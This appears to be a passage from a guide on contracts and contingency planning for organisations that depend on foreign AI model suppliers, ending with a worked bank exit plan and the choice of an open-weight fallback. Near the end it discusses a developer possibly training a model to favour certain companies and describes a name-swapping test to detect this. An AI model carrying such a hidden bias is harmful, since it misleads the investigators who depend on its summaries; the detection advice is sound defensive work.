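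Both statements can be true, because someone could have disconnected one person while the court's other accounts kept working. Who did so remains disputed. Microsoft's Hugh Milward told British MPs that the court had made the decision, "not Microsoft". Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company later apologised and asked for the record to be corrected, though Microsoft still says it was in contact with the court throughout. An operator's contract should therefore specify who may disable an individual account and on what grounds. The court backed up its evidence in case Microsoft had to leave, and in October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, a German open-source product.

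The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, in July 2025 because the Russian company Rosneft owns 49 percent of it. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara, although neither American nor Indian law required this, according to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). Nayara said it could not reach its own data or use software whose licences it had fully paid for. It went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had broken their contract. Microsoft restored the services two days after the court issued notice of the case, before the hearing.

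The contract helped Nayara because Microsoft had acted out of caution and could reverse its decision, whereas Anthropic was not free to restore Fable 5. An operator's contract should therefore allow the supplier to suspend service only as far as a law binding the supplier requires, and only for the users that law covers.

No contract clause could have prevented the strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. Cloud customers usually recover from the loss of a site by restarting in another region, but rules that keep data in the country hindered this. Such rules can reduce exposure to foreign governments, but they can also leave an operator with nowhere to restart its systems. They also narrow the choice of substitutes. Milward told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee in *Oral evidence* (2026) that 1,800 of the about 10,000 AI services on Microsoft's cloud were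 available from Britain. An operator under such rules could use a second site in another part of the country, or ask its regulator in advance for permission to keep an encrypted copy of its data abroad and the key at home.

### What each clause can enforce

The operator can ask for notice within 24 hours of any government order that affects its service or data. If the supplier stays silent without a legal reason, the operator can claim damages or end the contract. A secrecy order overrides the clause, so the supplier should also promise to seek permission to tell the operator, and to disclose the order once the secrecy ends. The clause should also cover voluntary reports, since Anthropic has agreed to report malicious activity without waiting for an order. Notice may still come too late to be useful. Anthropic announced the Fable 5 order on the day it arrived, and its customers lost access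 within hours.

Microsoft has made the best-known promise to contest orders, for its European cloud. Technology Record reported that the promise is binding in the company's contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. A hospital or a bank would have to ask for the same wording. Flyingpenguin's *The Empty Promise Microsoft Made to EU Customers* points out that the pledge covers orders to cut customers off, not American warrants for their data. Microsoft separately promises to challenge demands for European business and public-sector data, but only where it has a legal basis. An operator's contract can require a supplier to file a challenge by a set deadline and ask the court to pause the order. Unless the court agrees, the supplier must obey the order while the case continues, perhaps for years.

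Audit rights give the operator access to login records, subcontractor lists and the results of recovery tests. EU rules already require audit rights in banks' contracts for critical services. Large cloud providers prefer to hand over reports from auditors they have chosen. A small customer will rarely get more on its own, but several customers can appoint one auditor together. Secrecy laws may prevent a supplier from showing records of government requests, and a supplier may also withhold them by choice, so an auditor who finds no records cannot conclude that there were no requests.

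EU data-protection law lets customers object when a supplier adds a subcontractor that handles personal data. The contract should extend this right to any company that could stop the service, and let the operator leave without penalty if the supplier ignores its objection. Approving subcontractors does not protect the operator from an order to a company further up the supply chain. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost access too, and Anthropic planned to restore its own service first.

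The operator can limit telemetry by listing in the contract what the supplier may collect and how long it may keep the data. As with stored prompts, a limit on collection protects the operator better than a promise of confidentiality. The contract should also say that no product's terms can loosen these limits without the operator's signature, because new products often come with new terms. Anthropic, for example, required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks.

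A right to keep running installed software should have no end date, survive the contract and require no contact with the supplier. Nayara's paid-up licences did not help while Microsoft could block its access, so the operator has to test that the software works offline. The supplier's government can still forbid the supplier to send security patches, and it can attach conditions to equipment abroad. According to The National Law Review, the American rule of November 2026 requires anyone exporting advanced chips without a licence to tell the buyer that a later switch to a restricted use will need US permission. A seller cannot waive that condition by contract.

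Escrow means that a neutral company holds a copy of the source code or model weights and releases it if the supplier fails. The nearest published example is Microsoft's plan, reported by Fortune, to store code in Switzerland that European partners could use if Microsoft lost in court. Partners need more than code to run a cloud service, so a customer should ask whether they have ever built and started the service from that code. Developers of closed models have a strong reason not to give up control of their weights. American law could also block the release. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case for export control, because they are the technology itself. An escrow company that gave them to a foreign operator after an order might break the law, even if it had received them legally.

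Exit assistance covers the return of data in a usable format, staff time and a transition period. The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers a right to switch after at most two months' notice, normally followed by a transition of up to 30 days, and bans switching charges from January 2027. These rules depend on the provider still being allowed to serve the customer. If an order forbids all service, the provider may not even be able to return the files, so the operator should set up an automatic nightly export while relations are good.

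Damages are usually the weakest remedy, because many contracts excuse a supplier that was obeying the law and limit its liability to a year's fees. Under those terms, a bank that paid €300,000 a year and lost €2 million would recover at most 15 percent, or nothing if the supplier was obeying the law. Microsoft's promise to compensate for unlawful disclosures does not cover losses from a suspension. The bank can more realistically ask for a refund of prepaid fees and the right to end the contract.

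An operator with little bargaining power should concentrate on clauses that the supplier carries out before any dispute, such as handing over exported files or an offline licence. A foreign government can stop a company from keeping a promise later, but it cannot easily take back what the operator already holds.

### An exit plan for a bank

Suppose a bank uses a hosted American model to summarise suspicious payments for its investigators. Its exit plan starts with finding every program that uses the model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that some tools adopt a supplier's latest model automatically, and that others reach it through a second company or under another name. The bank's engineers can search its own code for model names, but they have to ask software vendors which models their products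 use. They should also log which model answered each request, since a supplier may pass some requests to a substitute.

The bank then chooses a second model and tests it on its own work. Its investigators pick 300 past cases and list the facts that each summary must contain. If the second model misses none of them, the bank can estimate the worst error rate that is still plausible, with about 95 percent confidence:

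highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases without an error

For 300 cases, that is 1 percent. The estimate holds only if future cases resemble the test cases, so the investigators should replace some test cases every few months. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check customer commitments and validation rules before switching models. The bank should check them now, because lawyers and regulators are unlikely to approve a new model outside business hours.

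Prompts also need to be adapted to a new model. An instruction that suits one model may produce long or badly ordered summaries from another, so the bank keeps a tested version for each model in plain text files outside the supplier's service. It also keeps the original text of its documents so that it can recompute their embeddings, the lists of numbers that many search systems use to represent a passage's meaning. One model's embeddings ordinarily do not work with another's, and recomputing them for two million documents at 50 a second would take about 11 hours.

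The bank decides to run the second model on its own accelerators, because renting them during a crisis could be difficult if other customers were looking for the same machines. The number it needs is:

accelerators = peak requests per hour × seconds per request ÷ (3,600 × requests handled at once)

With 800 requests in the busiest hour, 30 seconds for each and eight handled at once, the bank needs 0.83 of an accelerator. One would be barely enough, so the bank buys two in case one fails. In the meantime, it can run low-priority jobs on them, which also shows that they still work.

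Finally, the plan names someone who may order the switch at any hour, and a deputy. It includes a way to work without AI, with investigators reading the most serious cases themselves. The bank prints the plan, because a copy stored with the supplier might disappear along with the model.

### Rehearsing the disconnection

A rehearsal shows whether the plan works. Engineers block the supplier's addresses at the firewall, start a clock and switch to the fallback. The first rehearsal should take place on a quiet day with everyone warned, and a later one should start without warning at 10:21 on a Friday night. The pass marks below suit the invented bank, but a hospital would want a shorter delay for urgent cases.

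| What staff test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Decision | The person on call orders the switch within 30 minutes |
| First result | The fallback produces a correct summary within two hours |
| Full load | When engineers replay the busiest hour, 95 percent of summaries arrive within a minute |
| Quality | The 300 test summaries omit no essential fact, and investigators accept at least 90 percent of them |
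| Independence | Logins, encryption keys and search all work with the supplier blocked |
| Data | The restored case notes are no more than 24 hours old |
| Endurance | One team uses only the fallback for 21 days |
| Return | The bank switches back without losing or duplicating a case |

The 21 days are slightly longer than Fable 5 was unavailable, and long enough for an expiring licence or a full disk to cause trouble. Using one team limits the harm if the fallback performs badly. Most organisations would probably fail the independence test at first, because their staff log in to everything through one American company.

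The bank should fix each failure and repeat that part of the test within a month. It should rehearse again after any large change, such as a new version of the main model, because programmers may have started using features that the fallback lacks.

### Choosing an open-weight fallback

An open-weight model is the natural fallback because nobody can withdraw a copy the operator has already downloaded. Its output will usually be somewhat worse, because the best closed models tend to be better than the best open-weight ones.

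The strongest open-weight models may also need far more hardware than the bank's two accelerators, and a smaller model would be further behind. For summarising payments, the gap probably matters less than whether the bank has tested the model and adjusted its prompts. The gap would matter more to a company that hunts for software flaws, because its attackers may be using the newest models.

Choosing whose model to trust is harder. A European bank worried about Washington might get the best results from a Chinese model. If it runs that model on its own isolated machines, no prompts go to China, and a file format that cannot run code protects against malicious code in the model file. But the developer could have trained the model to treat certain companies leniently, which would be serious in a system that looks for suspicious payments. The bank can test for this by changing only the names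 and countries in past cases and comparing the model's summaries. This test would probably miss a bias that appears only with a rare phrase. The bank's government might also ban Chinese models from banking during the same crisis that made the fallback necessary, so the bank should ask its regulator about this beforehand.

An American open-weight model seems the better choice for this bank, even though the bank fears an American order. It would already hold the weights, and according to Harvard Law Review, US export rules make an exception for software that is already widely available. That model could also have a hidden bias, so the bank should run the same name-swapping test on it. The bank could also keep a European model, such as one of Mistral's, and send an investigator any case on which the two models give different results. The choice is easier for an American bank that fears losing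 its American supplier for commercial reasons. A Chinese operator can use a Chinese open-weight model without relying on a foreign developer.
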